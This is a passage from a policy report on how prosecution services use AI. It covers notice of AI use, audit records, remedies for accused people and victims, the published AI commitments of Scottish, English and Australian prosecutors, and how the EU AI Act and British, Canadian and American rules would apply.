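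Prosecutors can object that notice would expose confidential legal work, and this is a good reason to leave some prompts out of it. A prompt such as "What is the weakest part of our case?" shows what the prosecutor is worried about, and legal privilege or similar protections may cover it. But privilege is a poor reason to give no notice at all, because saying that AI summarised the phone messages reveals no strategy. If the two sides disagree about a particular prompt, a judge could read it privately.

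A duty to declare every use would also produce many pointless notices, and if every document carried the same one, defence lawyers would stop reading it. The Civil Justice Council would exempt spelling and grammar checks, formatting, accessibility software and transcription. It expects that lawyers will soon struggle to tell when they have used AI, because developers are building it into ordinary legal software.

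Transcription does not belong on that list in criminal cases, because a transcript can easily omit a word that a claim of self-defence depends on.

Disclosure may also lead a judge or jury to distrust an accurate translation because AI produced it, and prosecutors may then avoid a useful tool or hide that they used it. A bare "AI-translated" label makes this worse, because it does not distinguish a translation that an interpreter has checked from one that nobody has read. The statement "AI translated these messages and a qualified interpreter checked them against the originals" describes the translation more fairly and is more useful to the defence.

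### Which uses should require notice?

One way to leave out trivial uses is to require notice only when an AI output could affect a decision, a piece of evidence or a submission to the court. The Civil Justice Council's similar test for witness statements is whether AI "generated or influenced" the substance, with a focus on "the result of such use", according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026).

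In the pub fight case, the rule would exempt a tool that schedules the hearing or corrects the spelling in a letter to the victim. It would cover the summary of the phone messages, even if the summary never left the prosecutor's office. It would also cover an AI edit of a legal argument. Such an edit looks like spell-checking, so a list of exempt tasks could easily include it, but according to the former Nevada County prosecutor, it can insert citations.

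It is harder to decide whether prosecutors should disclose AI use in legal research. A model influences the argument when it suggests a judgment, but once the prosecutor has read the judgment and cited it correctly, the court gains little from knowing how the prosecutor found it. An exception to disclosure for authorities that the prosecutor has read would be reasonable. The exception would not help the accused if the model had missed a judgment in their favour, though lawyers also miss judgments without AI.

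Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* fear that the word "influenced" could cover routine preparation and research. Applying the word also requires people to judge how much a machine swayed them, which is hard for a prosecutor affected by automation bias.

A better question is whether an unnoticed error or omission in the AI's output could have changed the decision, evidence or submission. An office can answer this in advance for each tool and task, without asking prosecutors to judge whether the output influenced them. Almost every AI summary of evidence would then need a notice, but a sentence or two would be enough. The rule would still miss prosecutors who don't realise they are using AI, such as those who read an AI answer at the top of their search results.

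Any such rule must also specify who is notified. In Latvia, notice goes to the court and the defence, but if a prosecutor drops a case before charge, there is no court and perhaps no defence lawyer. The victim then has the most reason to question the decision. CEJA's guidelines are better on this point because Pizarro Zúñiga wants people subject to decisions made with AI tools to be told "promptly and clearly" what role the tools played, as far as confidentiality and security allow, and he includes victims among those whose procedural rights need protection.

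### What an audit record can prove

Finding out what went wrong requires an audit record, a stored account of what happened, because a notice shows only that AI was involved. The CEJA guidelines require every relevant use of AI to leave a record of at least the input data, the model version, the output, the human review and the final decision.

Suppose the prosecutor in the pub fight case gave an AI assistant 4,200 phone messages, read its summary and charged the suspect with inflicting grievous bodily harm. The summary left out the message about "sorting out" the suspect.

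| Entry | What it would contain | What it could later prove |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The 4,200 messages and the prosecutor's instructions | Whether the tool received the missing message, and whether the instructions mentioned self-defence |
| Model version | The product, version, settings and date | Whether a fault discovered later affects this case |
| Output | The summary exactly as the tool produced it | Whether the tool or a later editor left the message out |
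| Human review | Who checked the summary, when, which messages they opened and what they changed | Whether anyone looked at the evidence before the charge |
| Final decision | The charge, the time and the prosecutor's reasons | Whether the prosecutor considered self-defence, and on what evidence |

*An audit record for one charging decision*

Someone who reads the entries together can find where the mistake happened. If the message is missing from the input, the police may not have extracted it from the phone, and a better model would not have helped. If it is in the input but not in the summary, the tool left it out. If it is in the summary but not in the prosecutor's reasons, the prosecutor overlooked it or thought it unimportant. The office would need to fix something different in each case.

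The input entry should include the prompt. CEJA's list does not mention prompts separately, but the prompt was the key evidence in Gibson's case. The record should also include the original output, because an investigator may be unable to recreate the summary a year later. A language model can give different answers to the same request, and developers withdraw old versions.

The entry for human review is the easiest to fake, because someone can tick "checked against source" without checking. Automatic logs are better evidence. If the log shows that the prosecutor approved the summary nine seconds after it appeared and opened no messages, the prosecutor cannot plausibly have checked it against the source. A log of 60 opened messages is more encouraging, but the prosecutor may have skimmed them, and people who know that the software counts clicks may click more.

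*AI Reliance, CPS practice and public law risk* (2026), an article by the law firm Irwin Mitchell, recommends a shorter record of whether the authority used AI, what it used it for, and how it validated the results. This record is easier to keep and may be enough for a routine letter, but it is not enough for a charging decision, because nobody else can repeat the check without the AI's output.

### What the accused or the victim can do

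The simplest remedy is to ask the prosecution service to review its own decision. A reviewing prosecutor can reconsider the evidence and stop the case without finding that anyone broke the law. A request that identifies the missing message will be much stronger than one based only on a complaint about AI.

But an internal review can be slow, and its reasons may stay hidden. In LYC, the CPS cited an invented judgment in its reasons for prosecuting a boy. His solicitors asked for a review in February 2026 but did not see those reasons until October, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026).

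Victims in England and Wales can use the Victims' Right to Review scheme to challenge a CPS decision not to charge a suspect or to end a case. A different prosecutor looks at the case afresh. That prosecutor should start from the phone messages, because the original summary would probably lead to the same conclusion. The scheme can't always reverse the decision, because if the prosecution has already offered no evidence in court, the defendant has normally been acquitted and the CPS can't simply restart the case.

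At trial, an English judge can exclude prosecution evidence if admitting it would make the proceedings too unfair. This power suits a witness statement that AI has rewritten, but it does little about an AI summary that only the prosecutor read, because the summary isn't evidence that the judge could exclude. The accused in the pub fight case would do better to obtain the message and show it to the jury. He wouldn't have to prove that the AI had failed, although a notice that AI was used might prompt his lawyer to ask for the messages.

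After conviction, the accused can appeal, but the Court of Appeal overturns a conviction only if it considers it unsafe. Appeals against sentence also depend on what difference the error made. Dolan and Hill explain that Gibson's appeal failed on this point because the AI-written statement had not increased his sentence.

### Why courts rarely overturn a decision to prosecute

A defendant can seek judicial review of a prosecutor's decision that relied on a bad summary, but English courts seldom stop a prosecution this way. In *Kebilene* (1999), the House of Lords held that courts could review the Director of Public Prosecutions' consent to a prosecution only if there was dishonesty, bad faith or some other exceptional circumstance. Defendants can normally raise their arguments at trial, and separate litigation beforehand causes delay.

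The High Court must also normally refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would have been much the same without the error. An accused person who proves that a summary left out a message may still lose, because a prosecutor who had seen the message could have charged him anyway. The boy in LYC lost for a similar reason.

If an audit record showed that a prosecutor had approved a charge without considering any of the evidence, the accused could make a different argument, that nobody with the legal power to decide had really decided. Pizarro Zúñiga thinks that decisions made without a prosecutor's real involvement may be open to challenge on this ground. No English case covered here has tested the argument, and a prosecutor who had read even part of the file would have a fair answer to it.

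Getting the record may be the harder part. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), defendants who suspected that prosecutors had charged them because of their race asked for the government's files. The Supreme Court held that they first had to produce some evidence that prosecutors could have charged similar people of other races but did not. A defendant who suspects that a biased AI tool influenced the charge could face the same obstacle, since the best evidence would be in the record they are trying to obtain.

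Victims have a somewhat better chance in the English courts. In *Manning* (2000), a death-in-custody case, the High Court said it would rarely interfere with a decision not to prosecute, but that the standard for doing so should not be too high, because the family had no other way to challenge the decision. It told the Director of Public Prosecutions to reconsider. A dropped case has no trial at which the missing evidence might emerge, so the victim depends more than the accused on being told about the AI and on someone having kept the record.

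Judicial review can therefore correct only a small share of AI errors in charging, because somebody has to discover the error, obtain proof of it and show that it mattered. Judges can do more at an early hearing, where they don't need to find that anyone acted unlawfully. English guidance already lets them ask lawyers about research done with AI, and they could likewise ask whether AI summarised the phone evidence and whether anyone searched the original messages for signs of self-defence. In the pub fight case, those questions might bring out the missing message before trial.

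## What do prosecution services promise the public about AI?

Anyone can read what a prosecution service has published about AI, while few defendants or victims will ever see an audit record. Services usually promise in these publications that people will make the decisions. Some commitments rule out a practice completely. Others include an exception such as "where appropriate", and many commit the service only to a procedure, such as keeping a register.

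### What Scotland's prosecutors rule out

In its AI statement of 13 November 2025, COPFS says it will not use unapproved AI tools for its work, use AI to make decisions, or upload information to AI systems that do not meet its policies and standards. It allows no exceptions.

The ban on unapproved tools is the easiest to apply. An employee who pastes a witness statement into a personal chatbot account has broken it, even if the chatbot's answer is accurate. COPFS could check its network records for breaches. The ban does not cover misuse of an approved tool, which investigators are looking into at Derbyshire Police.

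The ban on AI decisions is less clear because COPFS does not define a decision. Read literally, the ban covers even trivial ones, such as blocking a suspicious email. But COPFS also says it may use AI to detect cyber threats and automate "workloads and workflows", among other things. It presumably means decisions about prosecutions, which would be sensible, but a reader still can't tell which tasks the ban covers. For example, it could cover a workflow tool that ranks cases, because the ranking determines which ones wait longest.

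A service can keep this promise and still let AI recommend what to do. Denmark does not let AI make prosecutorial decisions, but it lets prosecutors use AI to predict the outcomes of cases. COPFS has not announced plans to do this. Its list of possible uses does not mention prediction, but it describes the list as incomplete.

At the start of the statement, COPFS promises more broadly that AI will not "replace the judgement of our skilled people". This promise would rule out a prosecutor accepting every prediction without thinking, but it is much harder to enforce because such acceptance leaves no trace in the file.

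### Oversight at every stage, checks where necessary

Under the heading "Human oversight at every stage", COPFS promises "adequate" oversight and says that a qualified member of staff will check AI-assisted output "where necessary". In its principles, it similarly promises to verify AI-generated content "when necessary to ensure accuracy".

The heading and the promise do not strictly contradict each other, because people can oversee a system by choosing it, testing it and limiting its use, without reading everything it produces. COPFS may also use AI to give information to the public. A duty to check every output would rule out a chatbot that tells a victim at midnight what will happen at a hearing, because no member of staff could check the answer before the victim reads it.

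Someone who reads only the heading will expect more than COPFS has promised. The statement does not specify who decides when a check is necessary, or on what basis. "Qualified" could mean a prosecutor or an administrator who has completed the software training.

The phrase "where necessary" also makes it hard to show a breach before something goes wrong. If nobody checks a summary and no problem appears, the check looks unnecessary. COPFS can accept that a check was needed once the summary is found to have left out important evidence, but by then a prosecutor may have relied on it. COPFS could keep "where necessary" for letters about hearing dates and promise that a prosecutor will search the original evidence before relying on an AI summary to prosecute anyone.

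The promise to explain AI use to the public is even more qualified. COPFS will apply "a risk-based approach" and, "where appropriate", will "take steps" to provide details of how and why it uses AI. It will ensure explainability "wherever feasible". Some caution is reasonable, since details of a search tool might help a suspect hide evidence. But if COPFS publishes nothing about a particular task, an accused person can't tell whether it uses no AI there or considers disclosure inappropriate.

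COPFS says it will bring specialists together when it considers an AI service, ensuring that "all potential impacts are fully understood". Nobody can guarantee that for a language model, because its answers vary with the request and the material it receives, so the promise could do with a qualification. Staff who know that COPFS cannot keep the promise literally will have to guess how much review it expects.

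### Registers, boards and benefits

Much of the rest of the statement describes procedures. COPFS promises to keep an internal register explaining what each AI tool does and to record its AI use on the public Scottish AI Register. It also promises an ethics and governance board, continuous training, regular testing, and an assessment of whether each system complies with the law and respects human rights.

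Outsiders can check some of these promises fairly easily. Anyone who learns that COPFS uses a tool can look for it on the public register, where COPFS has promised to explain "why, when, and where" it uses AI. But neither this register nor the planned registry of police tools can show what happened in a particular case. A prosecution service can also keep a promise to have a board even if the board approves every proposal.

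COPFS promises to measure the benefits of its tools and to track them through internal governance. It makes no equally specific promise to measure how often the tools leave out evidence or how often staff notice. A tool that saved time would look successful even if it often omitted evidence.

| COPFS's promise | Type | What would show a breach | Who could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unapproved AI tools | Absolute | One use of such a tool | COPFS, from its network records |
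| No decisions by AI | Absolute, but with "decision" undefined | A decision that no person considered | COPFS, if it keeps detailed logs |
| Staff check output "where necessary" | Qualified | An unchecked output that clearly needed a check | Usually whoever discovers the error |
| Details for the public "where appropriate" | Qualified | Very little | Hardly anyone |
| Entries on the Scottish AI Register | Procedural | A tool in use with no entry | Anyone who knows about the tool |
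| Measurement of benefits | Procedural | No measurements | COPFS and its auditors |

*How easily people could test some of COPFS's promises*

### The CPS's promise about legal decisions

The CPS made its clearest promise in *CPS 2025*, its now-expired strategy for the five years to 2025, which said that the CPS's legal decisions "will always be made by our expert prosecutors". "Legal decisions" is narrower than COPFS's "decisions" and easier to understand. The promise does not require prosecutors to see the evidence themselves, so a prosecutor who charged someone after reading only an AI summary would not break it.

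The replacement, the CPS's *Crown Prosecution Service 2030 strategy*, does not repeat the promise. It mentions AI only as transforming society, alongside declining trust and changes in attitudes between generations. The omission is weak evidence of a change of policy, because *The Code for Crown Prosecutors* still gives charging decisions to prosecutors. But the word "always" comes from a document that is no longer in force.

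The CPS also published an AI statement in June 2025. In its mission statement, the CPS promises to use AI "ethically to enhance efficiency in the delivery of justice" and uphold the highest legal and service standards. According to the University of Oxford's *United Kingdom*, another country survey from the AI Justice Atlas, the CPS also committed to human oversight and to promoting transparency about its AI use.

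In the same month, on 3 June, the CPS produced the first document that cited the two invented extradition cases. The AI statement may have come out after that, and a new policy takes time to reach every lawyer. But Rose reported that the CPS has since had to admit that a case cited in its decision to prosecute a child did not exist. Sweeting, the judge in the extradition appeal, thought that greater use of AI in legal work might be "both necessary and beneficial". He saw the danger in using it "without appropriate oversight", a phrase that does not specify what a lawyer has to do.

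The CPS has more specific internal documents. According to its *Corporate governance report* for 2024–25, it has developed a "responsible AI policy" and an AI security and ethics framework, and it considers AI a "high-risk area". A policy for staff is the natural place to specify who checks which outputs. Anyone who cannot find the text can request it under freedom of information law, though the CPS can withhold some information. The CPS received 917 such requests that year and answered 92% of them on time.

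The CPS describes this work under cyber security, and the public contact for its letter-drafting tool is the cyber security team. That team is well placed to prevent leaks and attacks, but it is less clearly suited to noticing that a summary has left out evidence of self-defence, which can happen without a leak or a software malfunction. The six principal risks the CPS listed for the year include a cyber attack but not AI mistakes in casework.

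### Hours saved and errors counted

The CPS is more ambitious when it writes about productivity. Its business plan for 2026–27, *Our future*, says that AI can make it "more productive and agile". A CPS procurement page, *Microsoft Co-Pilot*, describes a plan to use AI to "change the game" and transform its processes. The page also lists a notice of termination, which would end that procurement but not necessarily the use of Copilot. The University of Oxford reports that the CPS received an extra £96 million for 2026 to 2029, partly to develop its use of AI.

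A service could transform its processes and still leave every charging decision to a prosecutor. But the new processes would probably change what prosecutors read before they decide, and the promise about legal decisions does not cover that.

Most of the figures the CPS publishes are about time. The CPS's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-2026* (2026) credits new digital tools with saving 3.4 million hours. That would be about 425 hours for each of its roughly 8,000 staff, or about a quarter of a full-time working year. The headline figure does not separate AI from other software or show whether the CPS subtracted the time people spend checking what the tools produce.

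The CPS already publishes its mistakes in handling data. In 2024–25 it counted 2,188 unauthorised disclosures of personal data and 50 cases of lost data, and it described most as very minor. Its annual report could sensibly include a similar count of AI errors in casework, along with the number of outputs staff checked to find them. Without the number of checks, an office that checked very little would appear to make very few errors.

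### The record of the letter-drafting tool

The CPS is much more specific about its Correspondence Drafting Tool. In a transparency record published on 28 August 2025, the CPS says the tool takes information from its case management system and uses fixed rules to choose a template. A language model chooses the template when the rules can't, and turns legal language into plainer text. Staff then edit the draft and send it through several layers of review. They previously wrote these letters in Word, and the CPS acknowledges that copying the information by hand could introduce errors.

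The tool had handled only 230 requests when the CPS completed the record. On average, the model received about 1,850 tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) and produced 86, or perhaps 65 words. A careful person could check that much text against the case file, so relying on human review is far more reasonable here than it would be for a summary of several thousand messages.

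But 230 requests are too few to measure how often a rare error occurs. If 1% of the outputs contained a serious mistake, there would still be about a 10% chance of finding none in the pilot.

The CPS also states that the tool has no effect on decision-making. This is probably true of its own charging decisions, because the letters usually explain decisions already made. But a letter could affect whether the person who receives it challenges the decision. In the pub fight case, suppose the CPS decides not to charge because the prosecution probably couldn't disprove self-defence. If the model simplifies this to "what happened was not a crime", the injured man may think there is nothing to challenge and never ask for a review. It is unclear from the record whether the pilot includes letters of this kind. If it does, the person checking the letter needs to understand the legal reason as well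 as the plain English.

The CPS lists "hallucination or errors" as a main risk and relies on human checks to control it, supported by training, a usage policy and regular audits. If an author, a reviewer and an approver each caught half of the errors independently, one error in eight would reach the recipient. But the checks are not independent if each person assumes that someone else has caught the errors, as may have happened with the invented extradition cases.

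The record contains no error rate for the model and no figure for how many errors staff caught. The CPS writes that it compared the model's performance with the manual process and collected user feedback, but it does not give the results. It describes the output as "accurate and of high quality" but gives no measurement to support this. It does not list omissions as a separate risk, although a letter that left out a deadline could do real harm even if every sentence in it were true. The templates offer some protection because they have mandatory fields, and a blank field is easier to notice than a fact missing from a free-form summary.

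Once staff have finalised a letter, the CPS deletes the data from the tool. This protects victims and witnesses, but it probably also removes the model's draft. If so, an auditor could compare the final letter with the case file, but couldn't tell how many of the model's mistakes staff had corrected. The CPS could keep a record of corrections without storing more personal data by having reviewers note the type of each one before it deletes the draft.

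The record is also unclear about which model the CPS used. The CPS names a version of GPT-4 but attributes all 230 requests to GPT-4o, a different model, and adds that it may use others later. If someone discovered a fault in one of these models, the CPS would need separate records to find the affected letters.

Readers can see most of these weaknesses only because the CPS published the record, which gives them much more to question than the promise to use AI ethically does. An equally detailed record of a tool that summarises evidence would be even more valuable, because errors in those summaries can affect who goes to court.

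### An Australian promise of no AI

Australia's federal prosecution service, the Commonwealth Director of Public Prosecutions, says in a statement reproduced in ANU Cybernetics' *CDPP* that it does not use AI internally or in any service or advice it provides to the public. This is the simplest of the claims, and a single example would disprove it. The office adds that it sees "significant potential benefits" in AI and is considering what other agencies are developing.

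Even this claim can become false without anyone noticing. A prosecutor who reads an AI answer at the top of a search results page has arguably used AI internally. An update can also add AI features to office software. To keep the claim accurate, a prosecution office would have to check what its existing software does, as well as control what it buys.

ANU Cybernetics has tracked the statement since November 2025 and marks sentences that come from a government template or also appear in other agencies' statements. These include the sentence naming an official accountable for AI and several about governance, monitoring and privacy. The claim that the office uses no AI is in the office's own words. Shared wording isn't necessarily bad, since agencies can have the same duties, but this statement contains nothing specific to prosecution, such as a promise about who would make charging decisions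 if the office adopted AI.

The tracker also shows how the office kept its promise to update the statement at least every 12 months. The early tracked versions were dated 28 February 2024, which would have made the statement more than eight months overdue when tracking began. The date was probably a mistake, because the government policy that the statement follows took effect only in September 2024. The office later changed the date to February 2026 but left its description of AI use unchanged. If the office still used no AI, nothing else needed to change, but readers can't tell from the new date whether anyone checked that the description was still accurate.

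### What a published promise can achieve

A public promise can help the staff who have to keep it. If a manager wants a case file put through an unapproved chatbot, a junior prosecutor can point to COPFS's ban and refuse. Without the ban, the prosecutor would have to argue from general principles with someone who controls their workload. Journalists, inspectors and members of parliament can also quote a service's own words when they ask about a failure, and the service can't easily reply that nobody expected a human check.

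Published policies can have legal force, because British courts generally expect public bodies to follow them unless there is a good reason not to. In *Lumba* (2011), the UK Supreme Court ruled against the Home Office for detaining foreign nationals under a secret policy that contradicted its published one. A prosecution service that promised to check every AI summary but secretly told staff not to would struggle to defend itself in court. If it had promised to check summaries "where necessary", a court would have much less to enforce.

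A service could keep all its promises and still make the mistake that oversight is meant to prevent. In a Scottish version of the pub fight, a prosecutor who has completed the training might use an approved assistant to summarise the phone messages. The tool is on the public register, and the ethics board has assessed it. The summary omits the message about "sorting out" the suspect but reads well, so the prosecutor sees no need for a further check, decides to prosecute and remains accountable for the decision. It would be hard to show that COPFS had broken any of the promises described here, except perhaps the one qualified by "where necessary".

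The same case would clearly breach a rule requiring prosecutors to search the original messages for evidence supporting the likely defence. But specific rules can ban harmless uses, as Finland's rule on drafting does, and a rule written for one product may make little sense after the next update. COPFS could deal with this by keeping its general statement, publishing short instructions for each tool, and revising them when the tool changes.

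Services also have an incentive to stay vague. An office that tests its summaries and publishes a 3% omission rate invites headlines and defence challenges. If it had never measured the rate, it could have kept describing its oversight as robust. The CPS promises in both of its strategies to be "honest if we make a mistake", but a service can keep that promise without looking for mistakes it doesn't know about.

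## How do these promises compare with the duties in other public-sector AI rules?

Often nobody outside a prosecution service can enforce its promises about AI. General rules on government AI sometimes add a regulator, a compulsory register or a fine. The strictest is the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law. The British, Canadian and American governments mostly issue instructions to their own departments.

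These rules cover much more than prosecution, so it is often unclear which prosecution tools they apply to. One hypothetical example is a tool for petty theft cases. A supermarket accuses a woman of stealing €40 of cosmetics. The software reads the security guard's statement, the till records and her previous convictions, and looks up similar cases. It then recommends whether to charge her, offer her an alternative to prosecution or drop the case, and a prosecutor decides. Latvia's tool for minor offences is the closest real example.

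### What the EU AI Act requires

Most of the Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Some fall on the provider, which develops a system or has it developed under its own name, and others on the deployer, which uses it. A prosecution office that builds and uses its own tool is both provider and deployer.

The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it while it is in use. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

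- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it safely.

The Act is unusual in naming automation bias, but the Joint Research Centre's experiment with recruiters and bankers suggests that awareness of it may not help much.

The deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The list does not mention time, but an office that gives a prosecutor two minutes for each file could hardly claim to provide the necessary support. The deployer must also monitor the system, and suspend it and inform the regulator if it appears to present a risk. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least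 six months and for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", which for a charging tool should mean at least until the case is over. A contested theft case can take more than six months to reach trial, so an office that kept logs only for the minimum period might delete them before the defence asked for them.

Before first using a high-risk system, a public authority must assess its effect on fundamental rights. The assessment covers who the system could harm, how people will oversee it and what the authority will do if something goes wrong. For the theft tool, the assessment could examine whether the tool recommends charges more often for people from poor neighbourhoods.

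The Act's most demanding check applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although states can waive this for law enforcement. The Act has no such rule for a recommendation to charge.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, partly because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. The amendments took effect six days before that start date, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The high-risk rules for uses such as prosecution now start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. The Act as first passed also gave public authorities until August 2030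 to adapt systems already in use, so an office that launches a tool before the high-risk rules start may have longer.

The amendments weakened one duty that already applied. Organisations had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

### Is a recommendation to charge high-risk?

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count public prosecutors as law enforcement authorities, but that alone does not make their tools high-risk. The list does not include recommending a charge. Its five law enforcement uses are assessing someone's risk of becoming a victim, detecting lies, evaluating the reliability of evidence, assessing a person's past criminal behaviour or risk of offending, and profiling people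 during an investigation or prosecution.

The theft tool could still qualify because of the steps it takes to reach its recommendation. If it checks whether the guard's statement is consistent with the till records, it is probably evaluating the reliability of evidence. If it uses the woman's convictions to estimate whether she will steal again, it is assessing her risk of reoffending. A simpler version that only checks whether the file contains some evidence on each element of theft might fall outside all five categories.

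A separate entry covers tools that help a "judicial authority" to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to the facts of a case. A tool that recommends charges fits that description almost exactly. But according to the European Commission, whether a prosecutor counts as a judicial authority depends on the prosecutor's institutional independence and on what the tool is for. For independence, the Commission's draft cites rulings on who may issue a European arrest warrant. In 2019 the CJEU held that German prosecutors' offices did not qualify because the executive might influence their decisions. On the same day it held that Lithuania's Prosecutor General did qualify.

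If regulators follow those rulings, the same tool could be high-risk in Vilnius but not in Berlin. Prosecutors in Berlin, who are more exposed to political influence, would then have fewer duties when they use it.

The tool's purpose also matters. The Commission explains this entry mainly in terms of judging cases. A prosecutor who charges someone leaves the judging to a court, but a Latvian prosecutor who closes a minor case with a penal order comes much closer to judging it. As one example of a high-risk system, the Commission describes a tool for judges that extracts the facts of repetitive cases, searches earlier decisions and suggests text for the new one. The Latvian tool does much the same for prosecutors, so it is a strong candidate for the high-risk category.

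These guidelines are still a draft. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission (2026) acknowledges in the draft's introduction.

The draft states clearly that an office cannot take a tool out of the high-risk category simply by having a person make the final decision. Prosecution services tend to cite human involvement as the reason the public need not worry, but under the Act it is one of the duties that apply because a tool is high-risk.

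### Tools that escape as "preparatory"

A system on the high-risk list can be exempt if it does not pose a significant risk. The Act exempts systems that perform narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, improve work a person has already completed, or detect unusual patterns in past decisions. The provider judges for itself whether one of these exemptions applies. A system that profiles people is never exempt.

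Some of these exemptions cover useful checks. The Commission would exempt a tool that compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and lists factual questions the draft has not addressed. A version for prosecutors could flag the absence of self-defence from the written reasons for a charge. The exemption for detecting patterns suits software that, once the prosecutor has decided, flags charges that are out of line with similar cases.

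Language editing is a harder case. The Commission would exempt software that improves the style of a judgment "without changing the content", but in Nevada County, AI editing may have added invented citations. A provider has to test a tool to know whether it leaves the content unchanged, and the exemption would remove the duty to run the tests the Act requires.

The examples in the draft guidelines and on the European Commission's page about law enforcement tools show where it draws the line.

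| Tool | The Commission's draft view |
|---|---|
| Transcribes a hearing | Not on the high-risk list |
| Builds a chronology from the evidence, or searches it | Not on the list if it draws no conclusions |
| Collects and sorts convictions and probation reports for officers | Exempt as preparatory |
| Selects the key arguments from a transcript | May be high-risk |
| Assesses a witness's credibility from the consistency of their statements | High-risk |
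| Chooses precedents by analysing the facts of a case | High-risk when a judicial authority uses it |

*How the Commission would classify some tools for evidence and law*

The chronology is the most doubtful of these. In the pub fight case, software that builds a timeline from several thousand messages has to select which ones count as events. It could leave out the message about "sorting out" the suspect without drawing any conclusion.

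The draft partly deals with this by treating connected components as one system. If an office feeds the chronology into a tool that assesses the credibility of witnesses, and the result influences the charging decision, the whole combination is high-risk. But if a prosecutor decides directly from the same chronology, the system that produced it may fall outside the high-risk rules, even though a message missing from the chronology could affect the charge equally in both cases.

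General assistants such as Copilot raise another problem, because classification depends on the provider's intended purpose. An office that formally gives such an assistant a high-risk task can become its provider and take on the provider's duties. The legal position is much less clear when one prosecutor, without telling anyone, asks the assistant whether a witness is believable.

### A register that the public cannot read

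Providers must register high-risk systems in an EU database, and public authorities must register their use of them. Entries for law enforcement tools go into a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open, according to the European Commission's *Article 49* page. These entries also omit some of the information that the Commission's *Annex VIII* page lists for normal entries. The provider need not describe the system's data and operating logic, and the authority need not summarise its assessments of fundamental rights and data protection.

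This restriction does not apply to tools for judicial authorities. If the theft tool counts only as a judicial tool, the public could read a summary of the rights assessment. If it counts only as a tool for evaluating evidence, even the regulator's copy of the register would lack that summary. It is unclear from the two pages which rule applies to a tool that is both.

Providers must also register the tools they consider exempt. Under the 2026 amendments, they must name the exemption they rely on but no longer have to summarise their reasons. For law enforcement tools, the entry does not include the exemption either. A regulator would see what the tool is for but would have to ask the provider for its written assessment. Tools that were never on the high-risk list, such as the chronology, need no entry.

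The Act also does little to ensure that the accused are told when AI is used. A deployer must normally inform people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, but for law enforcement, the Law Enforcement Directive's disclosure rules apply instead. These mainly require general facts, such as who is processing the data and why, and states can delay or withhold some of that information to protect an investigation. The woman accused of theft could therefore learn more under Latvia's existing duty to notify the defence than under the AI Act.

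Enforcement is stronger on paper. Data protection authorities, or bodies with similar independence, will supervise law enforcement tools, and anyone can complain to them. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But each country decides whether and how much its public authorities can be fined, so a prosecution office in some countries may face no fine.

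### Britain relies on guidance and published records

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Government Digital Service's *AI Playbook for the UK Government* (February 2025) gives departments ten principles, including meaningful human control at the right stages. Departments must decide which stages those are, much as COPFS must decide when a check is "necessary". The Playbook is guidance, so no regulator can fine the CPS for ignoring it. COPFS has promised to align with "Scottish and UK standards for safe and ethical AI use", but this promise does not make those standards legally binding.

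The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is firmer, because government policy requires central departments to publish a record of any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or that interacts with the public directly. No statute backs this requirement, and departments can withhold details for reasons like those in freedom of information law, which include harm to investigations and prosecutions. The Scottish AI Register, which COPFS has promised to use, does a similar job for Scottish public bodies and also has no statute of its own.

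The CPS's record of its letter-drafting tool follows the form of the British standard, which covers matters such as ownership, human review, appeals, testing and risks. The CPS names the Deputy Director of Digital Change as the person responsible for the tool. It reports workshops on the tool's possible harms, an approved ethics and security assessment, and tests with anonymised letters. On appeals, it says only that its ordinary complaints procedures apply to the letters.

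The EU would probably have required much less of this information. The Commission treats software that turns judgments into plain summaries for the public as ancillary to the work of the courts, and the CPS's letters are similar, so the AI Act's register would probably leave the CPS's tool out. The British policy produced a detailed public record of it despite having no legal force. But if the CPS didn't want to describe a tool, nobody outside government could easily force it to publish, even if the EU would have required the tool to be registered.

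### Canada and the United States

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* is an internal rule that binds federal departments. It covers systems that make administrative decisions about people or help officials make them. A department must first complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result. This questionnaire places the system on one of four levels according to its likely effects. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision.

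The directive gives the affected person more than most of the other rules do. The department must announce in advance that it uses automation, explain the decision afterwards and tell the person how to challenge it. If a department ignores these duties, the consequences come mainly from within the government.

The main American rules are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued to federal agencies in April 2025. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators and provide appropriate human oversight. Affected people should be able to get a human review where appropriate. An agency that can't meet these requirements must stop using the system,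 though its chief AI officer can waive some of them. Agencies also publish yearly inventories of how they use AI.

The words "principal basis" create a problem much like the one in the SCHUFA case. A prosecutor could say that the evidence was the basis for charging the woman and that the software's recommendation merely confirmed it.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* opened for signature in September 2024. The EU, the UK and the United States signed it that month, and Canada signed in 2025. It takes effect after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members, and binds only those that ratify it.

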